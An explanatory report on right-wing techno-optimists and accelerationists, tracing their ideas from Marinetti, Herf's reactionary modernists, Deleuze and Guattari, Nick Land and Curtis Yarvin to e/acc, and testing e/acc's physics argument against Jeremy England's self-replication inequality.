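# Techno-optimists and accelerationists on the political right and their case for building advanced AI quickly

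## Who are the accelerationists and techno-optimists of the right?

Since about 2022, a group of technology investors, company founders and writers on the American right has argued that the United States should build advanced artificial intelligence as fast as it can and regulate it lightly. The people most often named are Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and David Sacks, though they agree with one another less than this grouping suggests. The group is small but very wealthy, and some of its members have shaped federal policy since January 2025.

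Techno-optimism is the belief that technology is the main source of human welfare and that more of it can solve most material problems. Accelerationism adds that societies should speed up technological and economic change and not try to steer or slow it. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022, whose members want unrestrained growth of technology, above all AI.

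Accelerationism is also the name of a violent far-right strategy. White-supremacist militants call themselves accelerationists because they hope to hasten the collapse of the existing order, through terrorist attacks and other means, and build a racial state in its place. The technologists instead want faster growth within a working market economy, and safe streets are among their most insistent demands.

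*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it. Alexander Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, an academic critique of the movement, points out that the term has no clear definition even though building AGI is the stated aim of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly every intellectual task. According to Thomas, the idea that it would arrive soon after machines matched people goes back to I. J. Good in 1965. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

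*AI safety* is work to prevent severe harm from AI, including loss of human control over it. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, lists dangers that include people using AI to take and keep power, AI systems taking over on their own, and humans slowly giving up their ability to steer events. *Preemption* is a federal rule that stops US states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Most of the people described here want such a rule for AI.

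### Two axes instead of one

People like Andreessen are hard to place on the usual left-right spectrum of American politics. He opposes the left on economic regulation and diversity programmes, so journalists call him a conservative, but he also wants machines to remake human life, which few conservatives have ever wanted. Two essayists dealt with this by using two axes instead of one. Richard Hanania, an admirer, named these people the "Tech Right" in *Understanding the Tech Right* (2023). N. S. Lyons, a critic with friends among them, called much the same people "right-wing progressives" in *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives*, published in The Upheaval in early 2024.

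One axis runs from equality to hierarchy, which Lyons treats as the essential difference between left and right. By his definition, right-wing people rank things and people, and think the ranking is just when it follows merit. Meritocracy therefore counts as right-wing, even without a king or nobility, because it ranks people by talent. The left puts equality ahead of other values. The other axis runs from keeping the past to welcoming change. Combining the two axes gives four positions.

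| | Keep or restore the past | Welcome change |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept hierarchy** | Conservatives; reactionaries | Tech Right (right-wing progressives); most libertarians |
| **Put equality first** | Egalitarians who distrust progress | The progressive left |

Hanania writes that members of the Tech Right accept inequality, as the right does, and are open to change, as the left is. He and Lyons say little about egalitarians who distrust progress. Gregory Conti, a Princeton political theorist who took up Lyons's label in Compact, offers Rousseau as an example. Conti considers Rousseau both the most democratic thinker of the French Enlightenment and its firmest sceptic about progress.

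Libertarians score almost the same as the Tech Right on both axes, and Hanania says the two groups are to a large extent the same. He finds two practical differences. The Tech Right dislikes public spending but will accept it for science and technology, and it wants tough policing, whereas many libertarians have backed criminal justice reform. Lyons sees a more fundamental disagreement about what government is for, which neither axis measures. Libertarians want a small state because their goal is liberty, while right-wing progressives think the state exists to maximise progress and will accept free markets, enlightened authoritarianism or even a monarch, depending on which delivers the most.

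Conti considers this group right-wing because it has a deep inegalitarian streak, is suspicious of too much democracy, and emphasizes public order. Hanania adds that the Tech Right thinks biology plays a large part in how individuals and groups fare. (Twin studies support a substantial genetic part in differences between individuals but do not establish it for differences between groups.) Both essayists argue that the group is not conservative, because conservatives want to conserve something. Lyons says that for anyone who expects the future to be better than the past in every way, nothing from the past deserves conserving. The group's policy views also differ from conservatism. Hanania's Tech Right likes legal immigration and fertility technology, and expects new inventions to be worth the disruption they bring to existing ways of life. He accepts the word "conservative" only if it means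 whatever opposes modern American liberalism.

Both men relied on reading and acquaintance rather than measurement, and the only survey in Hanania's essay is a poll of his own readers. Still, an admirer and a critic gave the same description, which is some reason to trust it. History also supports it, since the combination is much older than Silicon Valley. Conti's best example is Henry Maine, an English jurist who turned against popular government in the 1880s because he thought a wide franchise would have prohibited the power loom and the threshing machine.

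The word "hierarchy" is too broad. It covers both an investor who is unconcerned about income gaps and adherents of neoreaction, an anti-democratic online ideology, who would replace elected government with a chief executive. Both can accurately be called right-wing, but the label gives little indication of how much hierarchy each would accept.

### Dynamists and stasists

The axis of change predates both essays. Virginia Postrel (1998) proposed it as a replacement for left and right in *The Future & Its Enemies*. Her "dynamists" favour an open-ended society in which people experiment under predictable rules and produce progress that nobody planned. Her "stasists" want someone in charge of the future, and are either reactionaries, who chiefly value stability, or technocrats, who chiefly value control. Postrel begins with a 1995 episode of the CNN debate show *Crossfire*. The producers put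 Jeremy Rifkin, an anti-technology activist, on the left and the nationalist Pat Buchanan on the right, expecting them to argue. The two men repeatedly agreed with each other, including that the new high-tech economy was destroying jobs.

Lyons is only partly right that his right-wing progressives are Postrel's dynamists. Her dynamists share no political agenda, and many are liberals. She would call someone who accepts state direction of the economy because it brings faster progress a technocrat, and she counts technocrats among the stasists, who oppose dynamism. Dynamists can also disagree about AI. Toner, who applies Postrel's scheme to AI, agrees that some proposals from AI safety advocates are stasist, including the short-lived push in 2023 to license the training of frontier models. But she observes that a world in which AI has killed or disempowered everyone would not be dynamic.

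This report uses "right-modernist" as a description, not the name of a school, for right-wing thought that embraces modern technology and rejects a return to tradition. The closest label already used by a particular writer is a hostile one. John Ganz, in Unpopular Front's *Blood and the Machine*, calls what Hanania has found "reactionary modernism", the term the historian Jeffrey Herf used in 1984 for Germans who combined enthusiasm for machines with nationalist politics between the wars. Ganz is right that the pairing of anti-egalitarian politics with technology has precedents, some of them ugly. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because the people Hanania describes admire America as the heir of the Enlightenment, which Herf's subjects despised.

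### Five people and how well the labels fit

**Marc Andreessen** co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm a16z, and published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He is the easiest to classify because the manifesto endorses accelerationism by name, calling it "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". It lists deference to tradition among its enemies, but it also claims to share the "constrained vision" of the conservative economist Thomas Sowell and denies being utopian. Neither David Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, nor Lyons was persuaded.

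**Elon Musk** runs Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and bought Twitter in 2022. Lyons calls him the most famous right-wing progressive in the world, arguing that Musk values free speech as a means to innovation and to settling other planets. In 2022 the columnist Ross Douthat called Musk a dynamist, since "conservative" did not fit and "libertarian" fitted only loosely. Postrel, in *Defending Dynamism and Getting Stuff Done*, largely agreed, but added that dynamism needs criticism and competition because not every new idea is a good one. Musk fits much less well as an accelerationist about AI. Thomas notes that he has praised the philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill, who both take the risk of human extinction seriously.

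**Peter Thiel** co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, and has funded right-wing politics for longer than the others. According to Hanania, he has long complained that progress has stalled in the physical world and continued only in software. Thiel has also said that transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body, does not go far enough. These views clearly favor change, but he is also a professed Christian who speaks at National Conservatism conferences alongside people horrified by transhumanism, so "hostile to tradition" describes him poorly.

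**David Sacks** founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and became the White House "AI czar" in Donald Trump's second term. He had left that post by June 2026, when *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Nora Moriarty, 2026) reported his warnings against overregulation. In September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and the network still described him as a top Trump adviser. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Shakeel Hashim, 2026) described him the same way in November. Hanania counted Sacks in the Tech Right from the start, and the label fits his views on AI policy.

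**James Pethokoukis** is an economic policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and the author of *The Conservative Futurist*. His views are the hardest to reconcile with Hanania and Lyons's argument, because he wants everything they say a conservative cannot want and insists on calling himself a conservative. He cites Ronald Reagan in support. In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #45* (August 2026), he recalls Reagan's fondness for Thomas Paine's line that "We have it within our power to begin the world over again", and Reagan's faith that technology could end the nuclear threat. His politics also differ from those of the other four. The Hub introduced him as a voice on the right who had turned away from Trumpism.

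Pethokoukis prefers to sort people into "Up Wing" and "Down Wing". According to The New Atlantis' *Accelerating to Where?*, he took the terms from the transhumanist F. M. Esfandiary, who published a manifesto for "Up-Wingers" in 1973. The economist Robin Hanson objected in Overcoming Bias that people at both ends of a good political axis would accept the words used to describe them. "Down Wing" fails that test, and "stasist" does little better.

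Who counts as a "conservative" depends on what the word means. If it means an attitude of preferring inherited ways, Pethokoukis is a right-modernist and his book's title is misleading. If it means conserving a particular inheritance, the answer depends on what Americans inherited. Corbin Barthold argues in City Journal that American conservatism never served a landed gentry or an established church, and that dynamism is built into it. Even Conti, who regrets it, agrees that what Americans conserve is largely liberal and partly radical. Hanania and Lyons are right about the attitude, but they have a weaker case for telling a Reaganite that he is not a conservative.

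### Enthusiasm for AI outside the right

None of these labels describes the technology industry as a whole. Hanania says the vast majority of employees' political donations go to Democrats, while chief executives and corporate political committees are more evenly divided. An essay in the Dublin Review of Books describes tech workers as overwhelmingly Democratic voters. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, calls himself politically homeless.

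Jasmine Sun, writing at jasmi.news in January 2025, placed the Tech Right inside a wider "progress coalition" that crosses party lines. Its members want more research funding, easier building and faster growth. Some are "abundance liberals", Democrats who blame shortages of housing and energy on too many rules. Sun stresses that a coalition is a temporary agreement about a few goals. Members of this one agree that they want more innovation, but have not settled which innovations they want or who should govern them.

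### Three camps on the right

By 2026 Republicans were arguing among themselves about AI. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, published in The American Conservative that August, sorted them into three camps.

The techno-optimists are the smallest camp, but they make up for it with money, energy and access to the White House. They expect AI to cure diseases and bring very fast growth, and they believe the US is in a race with China. They want federal preemption of state AI laws and the lightest possible regulation. The camp includes Sacks, Andreessen and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who now works for OpenAI and whom the magazine considers the camp's most eloquent spokesman.

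The sceptics come mostly from the religious and populist parts of the right. They worry about jobs, children, local communities and the power of a few companies, and they propose limits such as restrictions on minors' use of chatbots or on data centre construction. Senator Josh Hawley, the governors Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox, and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon have all voiced these concerns. Hanania reported in 2023 that Musk and Sacks were among DeSantis's most prominent supporters for president, although he saw nothing in the campaign that matched the Tech Right's beliefs. He thought they backed DeSantis as the most plausible opponent of "wokeness" other than Trump. Three years later, DeSantis opposed the Tech Right over AI.

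The largest camp lies between these two and includes the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans. The American Conservative compares its outlook to that of the Chamber of Commerce: for business, for growth, against regulation, and open to minor concessions. Its members might ask data centres to pay extra for electricity but not restrict their construction. Some, like Senator Ted Cruz, have weighed the question, but many others know little about it. They usually vote with the techno-optimists but without strong conviction, so both other camps need to persuade them.

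The magazine acknowledges that these tendencies have no sharp boundaries. Some optimists and some sceptics support government stakes in AI companies. Chip exports divide people who otherwise agree. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, favour selling advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, while the American Enterprise Institute, where Pethokoukis works, opposes it.

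## Where did right-wing accelerationism come from?

Right-wing accelerationism draws on largely unrelated sources: Italian art before the First World War, German nationalism after it, French left-wing philosophy of the 1970s, a group of academics at an English university in the 1990s, and American political blogs from 2007 on. Some of these thinkers were Marxists. Writers disagree about how much any of them influenced today's technology investors. They also tend to conflate the claim that the investors resemble these earlier thinkers with the claim that they learned from them, though the two claims need different evidence.

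### Machines and nationalism

The Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti published *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism*, the founding text of the futurist art movement, in the Paris newspaper *Le Figaro* on 20 February 1909. Marinetti (1909) begins with a story about rolling his car into a muddy ditch because two cyclists were in the way, and climbing out full of joy. In the eleven numbered articles that follow, he declares that a roaring car is more beautiful than the Victory of Samothrace, a celebrated Greek statue. He also writes that futurists will destroy the museums and glorify war, "the world's only hygiene", together with patriotism and "scorn for woman".

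Many Victorians had admired machines for the goods they made, but Marinetti admired speed and force in themselves and attached them to Italian nationalism. The futurists soon had a political programme too. According to Sudbrack (2026), in *Neo-Reactionary Futurism*, they wanted a state run by twenty technicians. They supported Mussolini at first, but many left when he came to terms with the monarchy and the Church, which they had hoped to overthrow. Marinetti kept his ties to Fascism for life.

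Unlike the Futurists, who rejected the past, some nationalist writers and engineers in Germany after 1918 embraced both the past and modern machines. Jeffrey Herf called them "reactionary modernists". The German right had traditionally blamed industry for breaking up the old community, but Herf argues that these writers separated technology from the things they hated. As Sudbrack summarises it, they blamed liberalism, capitalism and Jews for a materialism driven only by profit, and treated engineering as a spiritual expression of German culture. They also thought that only a strong authoritarian state could put technology to proper use. Ernst Jünger's *The Worker* (1932), for example, welcomed a new type of man who would leave the bourgeois world of the Enlightenment behind.

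John Ganz, writing in Unpopular Front, says the reactionary modernists wanted an alternative modernity, with advanced industry but without liberalism, democracy or equality. Most nineteenth-century liberals had assumed that science, markets and free government would advance together. The reactionary modernists' lasting contribution was the idea that a technological society didn't have to be liberal.

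### An idea from the French left

The word "accelerate" came into right-wing accelerationism by another route, starting with *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). In that book, the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari tried to explain why capitalism had survived the revolt of May 1968. They used the term "deterritorialization" for the freeing of people, things or activities from the arrangements that hold them in place.

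In a farming village, custom may determine who works which field, whom people marry and what they owe the landlord. When a factory in the city starts paying wages and outsiders start buying fields, the land becomes an asset with a price, the farmer becomes a worker who could work anywhere, and the old obligations lapse. Capitalism constantly breaks up old arrangements in this way, but it also builds new fixed ones, such as the company town and the nation state. Deleuze and Guattari called this rebuilding "reterritorialization".

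Deleuze and Guattari asked what a revolutionary should do about capitalism. One possibility was for poor countries to withdraw from the world market. The other was to go further in the direction the market was already moving and "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche. Marx had said something similar in 1848, when he told an audience that he favoured free trade because it would hasten the social revolution. Deleuze and Guattari phrased their suggestion as a question followed by a "perhaps", but their later readers mostly dropped the hesitation.

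### Nick Land's feedback argument

Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. In 1995 he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a collective that mixed French theory with science fiction, dance music and the occult. Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* says the group eventually used a lot of amphetamines. The CCRU's circle included the critic Mark Fisher and the musician Steve Goodman.

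Land changed Deleuze and Guattari's philosophy mainly by removing human beings from its centre. Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* describes a talk in which he looked at the Black Death from the rats' point of view. When an older professor asked how this related to human experience, Land replied that human experience deserved about as much study as that of sea slugs. Deleuze and Guattari had hoped that pushing capitalism further would liberate people, but Land was interested in the process itself, whatever it did to people. In a 1993 essay, he called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from human resources.

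Land set out the reasoning most clearly much later, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), which borrows it from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. The version below adds one step from an earlier essay.

1. Some systems correct their own drift. A thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm and on when it gets too cold, so the temperature stays about the same. Engineers call this negative feedback, and Land identifies it with territorialization.
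2. Other systems amplify their own drift. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, each pass makes the sound louder until it howls. This is positive feedback, which Land identifies with deterritorialization.
3. Modern capitalism is a system of the amplifying kind. Commerce pays for industry, industry gives commerce more to sell, and the two excite each other in "a runaway process".
4. The tighter this loop becomes, the less it depends on anything outside itself. It has no goal except its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".
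5. The loop ends by making intelligence. This step comes from the essay "Meltdown" (1994), where "markets learn to manufacture intelligence" while politics tries to regain control.
6. Nobody can stop it by deliberation, because thinking takes time and acceleration leaves less and less of it. A public debate about slowing down will begin when it is already too late.

Land concludes from this that criticising capitalism from outside is pointless, and that the only way forward is more capitalism. He also welcomes the prospect of machines replacing humans, as few of the American investors who cite him would.

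The first two steps are ordinary engineering, and the third is a fair description of the past 250 years, in which profits paid for inventions and inventions made new profits. The argument is weaker after that, because positive feedback does not have to continue forever. Feedback from a microphone stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches full power, and an epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect. Whether capitalism has a similar limit is an empirical question, and Land offers no figures on it. Instead, he defines capital as whatever consistently feeds social acceleration. By that definition, even a government laboratory counts as capital if it speeds up technology, so no evidence could count against his claim.

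Land's forecasts have a mixed record. He told the *Guardian* in 1995 that a big upheaval would arrive in 1996, and the CCRU later had hopes for the millennium bug. Neither amounted to much. But "Meltdown" praised neural networks, which learn from examples, over AI that follows rules written by programmers, nearly two decades before neural networks became the dominant approach. Spike Art Magazine, which is critical of Land, grants that his picture of runaway technology now describes the present quite well, but it denies that this was inevitable and blames failures of policy and regulation. That objection challenges the sixth step, which assumes that institutions can only react slowly and never prepare.

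### States run as companies

The CCRU had expected digital networks to flatten hierarchies and dissolve individual identity. Facebook had nearly the opposite effect. By the 2010s Land was living in Shanghai and writing for right-wing blogs. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, based on a 2025 interview with him, argues that he changed sides less than people suppose, because he still wanted to free capitalism from whatever held it back. In the 1990s he had called this obstacle the "human security system", and he later blamed the progressive left for almost all of it.

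Nick Land's new politics came mainly from Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin started as a libertarian but decided that libertarians could never win, because any state they shrank would grow again. He thought nobody could abolish the state or limit it with a constitution, so he proposed giving it an owner. He called this "neocameralism", and Land's *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) quotes and explains it at length.

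Yarvin describes a state as "a business which owns a country". He would first work out who really holds power, including officials, judges, universities and the press, and convert that power into shares that the holders can sell. Shareholders would elect a board, which would hire and fire a chief executive. Residents would be customers with no vote, but they could move to another country if they disliked the service, and competition for residents is supposed to make the government serve them well. Land summarizes this as "No voice, free exit". Yarvin's closest historical examples are Frederick the Great's Prussia and, in modern times, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai.

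Drawing on the libertarian economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, Land also argues that democracy consumes the savings and long-term investment that technological progress depends on. In this argument, a king wants his country to keep its value because he owns it, whereas an elected politician controls it only temporarily and so has a reason to spend everything before the other party gets in. Yarvin and Land also think that universities and journalists work together to enforce progressive opinion, and Yarvin calls this network "the Cathedral".

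Hoppe has a point about incentives, since elected governments do often put the short term ahead of the long term. The rest of the scheme is much weaker. An ordinary company treats its customers decently partly because it is subject to courts and police, but a sovereign company would have no authority above it. Leaving is hard for anyone with a family, a house or a job, and another country has to be willing to let them in. An owner who lives off oil revenue might not need most of the residents at all. The examples are also selected from the successes. Many other governments without meaningful elections have been poor and brutal, and Yarvin's theory gives no reason to expect Singapore rather than one of those.

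The two halves of Land's thought are also hard to reconcile. Blaze Media's *Nick Land’s breed of arcane futurists declare war on time* quotes a line from his blog: "Neoreaction is Accelerationism with a flat tire". He meant that the left had built a brake on industrial capitalism and that the brake was working. But five years after *The Dark Enlightenment*, he described a brake failure in his introduction to accelerationism. If politics can slow the process that effectively, then the process is not beyond human control, and people can reasonably ask whether they want to slow it.

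The French writer Guillaume Faye similarly proposed an "archeofuturism" that would join advanced science to archaic values: ethnic identity, ancestor worship, rites of passage and open inequality. Sudbrack observes that Faye began with far-right identity politics and added technology, whereas Yarvin and Land's circle began with technology and moved towards reactionary politics. Faye also shared the Weimar writers' dislike of speculative finance. Land, whose thinking centres on markets, does not.

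### The left accelerationists

The name "accelerationism" came from the British theorist Benjamin Noys, who used it around 2010 to warn fellow leftists off the idea. A group of them adopted it anyway. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast*, a history by a writer sympathetic to this group, presents their movement as a response to the financial crisis of 2008, when capitalism had visibly failed and nothing replaced it. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto that called for using automation and modern technology to get beyond capitalism. This required separating technological progress from the market, a separation Land called "wholly artificial". But as Sudbrack points out, public money helped to develop the internet, microchips and artificial intelligence, so at least some acceleration has come from outside the market. Land was right about the movement's prospects, though. By 2017,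 as he reported, it had dissolved back into traditional socialism, and soon afterwards white-supremacist militants took up the word "accelerationism".

### Did these writers influence the Tech Right?

Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto is the best evidence that right-wing accelerationism drew on Filippo Marinetti and Nick Land. It quotes an unnamed "manifesto of a different time and place". Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) traces the lines to the seventh article of Marinetti's Futurist Manifesto and notes that Andreessen changed "poetry" to "technology". Marinetti had demanded that poetry be a violent assault on the unknown. Andreessen also lists Land among his "patron saints" and takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him.

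Other links are social. Andreessen's firm, a16z, discussed Land on one of its podcasts in October 2025 and introduced him as Silicon Valley's favourite Dark Enlightenment philosopher. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes a San Francisco party in Land's honour, where the guests included Yarvin, the musician Grimes and people from the technology industry. The effective accelerationists adopted the name and some of the physics-inspired language. JD Vance, now vice-president, mentioned Yarvin in a 2021 podcast while arguing that Trump should dismiss large numbers of civil servants. That is the closest to a direct link between these writers and government policy, but it concerns the civil service, not AI.

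These facts show that some powerful people have read Land and Yarvin and enjoy citing them, but not that the reading changed what anyone did. Andreessen's list has 56 names, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. He also reversed the idea he borrowed from Land. His techno-capital machine benefits human beings, whereas Land's uses them as a temporary host. He took Marinetti's sentences about struggle but left out the praise of war. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman all name Iain M. Banks, a socialist, as a favourite author (Boucher and McAvan, 2026, *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*). Reading Banks did not put these four on the left, so a reading list does not prove where someone's politics came from.

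The timing is also evidence against a strong claim of influence. In 2016, 80 percent of technology chief executives donated to Hillary Clinton or groups aligned with her, according to a Compact review of the book *The Nerd Reich*. By then Yarvin had been blogging for nine years and *The Dark Enlightenment* was four years old. A 2017 survey of 600 people in the technology elite found that 8 percent had voted for Trump. The ideas may still have had influence later, when circumstances made them attractive, but then something other than the ideas must explain the timing. Adrian Daub, a Stanford professor interviewed in Straight White American Jesus' *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), thinks the cause was a backlash by a few billionaires against being held to account.

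Land told Compact that he had "no idea" how much influence he had in the industry and wasn't in regular contact with anyone there. Trump's return to office had shocked him, since in the 2010s he had advised his readers to give up on politics and look for an exit. He then added that the question of his influence was backwards, because his ideas and the industry's came from the same future. That answer is hard to assess as evidence.

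Another reason for doubt is that scholars and journalists trace the movement to different sources. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) connects Thiel, Musk and Andreessen with the political philosopher Leo Strauss. The Guardian's *‘Headed for technofascism’* (2025) points to the worship of wealth and masculinity in the dotcom years, and Newser's *Silicon Valley's Anti-'Woke' Drive Isn't an 'Anomaly'*, a summary of the same essay, highlights the investor and anti-feminist writer George Gilder. Each of these origins is plausible, which suggests that plausible origins are too easy to find. A better test would be to ask what the investors would want if Land had never written anything. People with large stakes in AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer light regulation, and American business conservatives were asking for it long before Yarvin started blogging. Land and Yarvin probably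 gave some of these people a vocabulary, and perhaps more confidence in saying openly that they distrust democracy, but the case that they caused the demand for fast, lightly regulated AI is weak.

### Are they reactionary modernists?

The label "reactionary modernism" can be accurate even if nobody inherited the ideas from earlier reactionary modernists. Ganz, who defends the label, calls the return of these themes "apparently accidental and spontaneous" and infers that deeper social causes are producing them. He points to a belief in natural, often biological, hierarchy, and to Yarvin's mixture of monarchy and software. He considers Thiel the closest match because Thiel knows the German theorists Carl Schmitt and Oswald Spengler and prefers monopoly to market competition. Ganz also thinks Musk's attacks on George Soros recall the old contrast between the creative engineer and the Jewish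 financier. Jacobin's *Elon Musk Represents the Right’s New Reactionary Modernism* (2026) applies the term to Musk because he combines technological utopianism with warnings about the "great replacement", the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. But the article criticizes the book it reviews, *Muskism* by Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff, for focusing too much on ideology and neglecting the economic forces behind Musk.

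One objection to calling the Tech Right "reactionary modernists" is that they differ from Herf's Germans over the state as well as the Enlightenment. The Germans wanted the state to control the market for the sake of the nation, while Andreessen wants the state out of the way, and Meyer read his manifesto as libertarian capitalism. Land anticipated the accusation in 2012, remarking that "reactionary modernism" is basically what people mean by the "F" word, fascism.

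In Compact, Gregory Conti objects to the label "reactionary" because these people do not look to the past for models. He traces their thinking instead to Francis Bacon, who championed both science and the powers of the Crown, and then to Voltaire and other Enlightenment reformers who hoped that a strong monarch would sweep away custom and privilege. This lineage fits Yarvin surprisingly well, since his own favourite example is Frederick the Great and a shareholder state that competes for customers has no particular tie to a nation.

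The label fits some of these people much better than others. Faye fits every part of Herf's description. Musk has come closer to it since he began campaigning for nationalist parties such as Alternative for Germany. Thiel fits it in his reading and his doubts about democracy, but less in his economics. Andreessen borrowed a sentence from a futurist who became a Fascist, but his politics are those of a free-market liberal who has lost patience with voters and regulators, a type Conti traces back to the 1880s.

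## What does effective accelerationism claim, and does its argument from physics work?

The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) took "accelerationism" from Nick Land's tradition and "effective" from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of EA's members have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the top priorities. In May 2022 a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced e/acc as a rival to EA. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the name was a jab at EA, and Jezos admits that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost".

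In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (diyhpl.us, 2023), a transcript of an online discussion, Jezos recalls that he had worked in physics and fell in with a few other anonymous users, including bayeslord. They "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. Jezos stayed anonymous until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had founded Extropic, an AI hardware company. By then, Marc Andreessen and several dozen other prominent technologists had begun to align themselves with the movement, according to *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023).

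An effective altruist typically picks a goal, estimates how much each course of action would advance it, and pursues the best one. Verdon and bayeslord think nobody can forecast well enough to steer a civilisation this way, and that people who try will end up wanting control over everyone else. But they don't object to all safety work. Bayeslord has called it valuable "reliability engineering", adding that e/acc wants "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls both effective altruism and e/acc a thin philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's old impulses. Both movements tend to justify choices about AI today by their effect on a very distant future.

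### The argument in five steps

Two months after the announcement, the founders published their fullest statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), which offers "a physics-first view" of the movement. Readers need two terms from physics to follow it. *Free energy* is energy that can do work, like the energy in sunlight or petrol. *Entropy* measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts would look the same from outside. When an engine or an animal uses free energy, the energy ends up spread out as heat and total entropy rises, a process physicists call dissipation.

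1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Jezos and bayeslord take this from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls it "dissipative adaptation", and write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which it has happened.
2. Life is matter of this kind. Many copies of an organism use up free energy faster than one does, which is why living things replicate, and evolution is a special case of the same principle.
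3. Intelligence does the same job on a shorter timescale, by recognising patterns that lead to resources. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, so capitalism is a form of intelligence too.
4. Physics therefore favours bigger and smarter civilisations, which extract free energy "at grander and grander scales".
5. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up. Over-regulating or slowing AI works against it.

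Accelerationists often measure progress on the fourth step with the Kardashev scale, named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. In the scale's popular form, a Type I civilisation uses as much energy as its planet receives from its star, a level humanity has not reached. A Type II civilisation uses the star's entire output, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of a galaxy.

### What England proved

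The laws of motion for single atoms work equally well forwards and backwards. A film of two atoms colliding therefore looks just as plausible in reverse, though a film of an egg breaking does not. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks connected the two cases by showing that, for a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, the more heat a process gives off, the less likely its exact reversal becomes.

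England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended this relation from exact microscopic paths to conditions that an observer could recognise, such as "one bacterium" and "two bacteria". Each of these covers an enormous number of atomic arrangements, and averaging over them turns Crooks's equation into an inequality:

βΔQ + ln[π(II→I)/π(I→II)] + ΔS ≥ 0

- I and II are the starting condition and the later one.
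- π(I→II) is the probability that a system that starts in I will be in II after a fixed time.
- π(II→I) is the probability that the system will be back in I after the same length of time again.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- ΔQ is the average heat that the system releases into its surroundings on the way from I to II.
- β is 1 divided by the temperature of the surroundings, with temperature in units of energy. This makes βΔQ the entropy that the surroundings gain.
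- ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy.

If I and II both covered every possible arrangement, each probability would be 1 and the logarithm would be zero. The formula would then reduce to the second law of thermodynamics, that total entropy does not fall on average. England's version is stricter because a change that rarely reverses itself must produce more entropy than the second law requires.

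Suppose a molecule is a million times more likely to switch from shape I to shape II than to switch back, and its own entropy stays the same. The natural logarithm of one millionth is about −13.8, so βΔQ must be at least 13.8. At room temperature (300 kelvin), 1/β is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the switch must release at least 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat on average. If the forward switch were a trillion times more likely than the reverse, this minimum would only double.

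The inequality sets a minimum amount of heat that a one-way change must release, but it doesn't determine which changes will occur. The molecule could release ten times the minimum and still satisfy it. The formula also doesn't determine whether the switch will happen soon, or at all, because it contains only the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, a dry log would release a lot of heat by burning, and ash does not turn back into wood, but the log can lie in a shed for fifty years without catching fire.

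One of England's conclusions does sound like e/acc. If two self-copying molecules are alike in everything except the heat they give off, the one that dissipates more has "the potential to grow accordingly faster". But this is only a maximum growth rate, and a molecule can also raise its maximum by being simpler or by breaking down more easily. England's example is an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour and takes about four years to break down. He puts the minimum heat at 7 kilocalories per mole (the arithmetic gives 6.2 at 300 kelvin), and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts for tens of millions of years, so copying it through the same reaction would require 16, more than the reaction can supply. The more fragile molecule has the advantage here, which is a problem for anyone who reads the mathematics as favoring ever more impressive structures.

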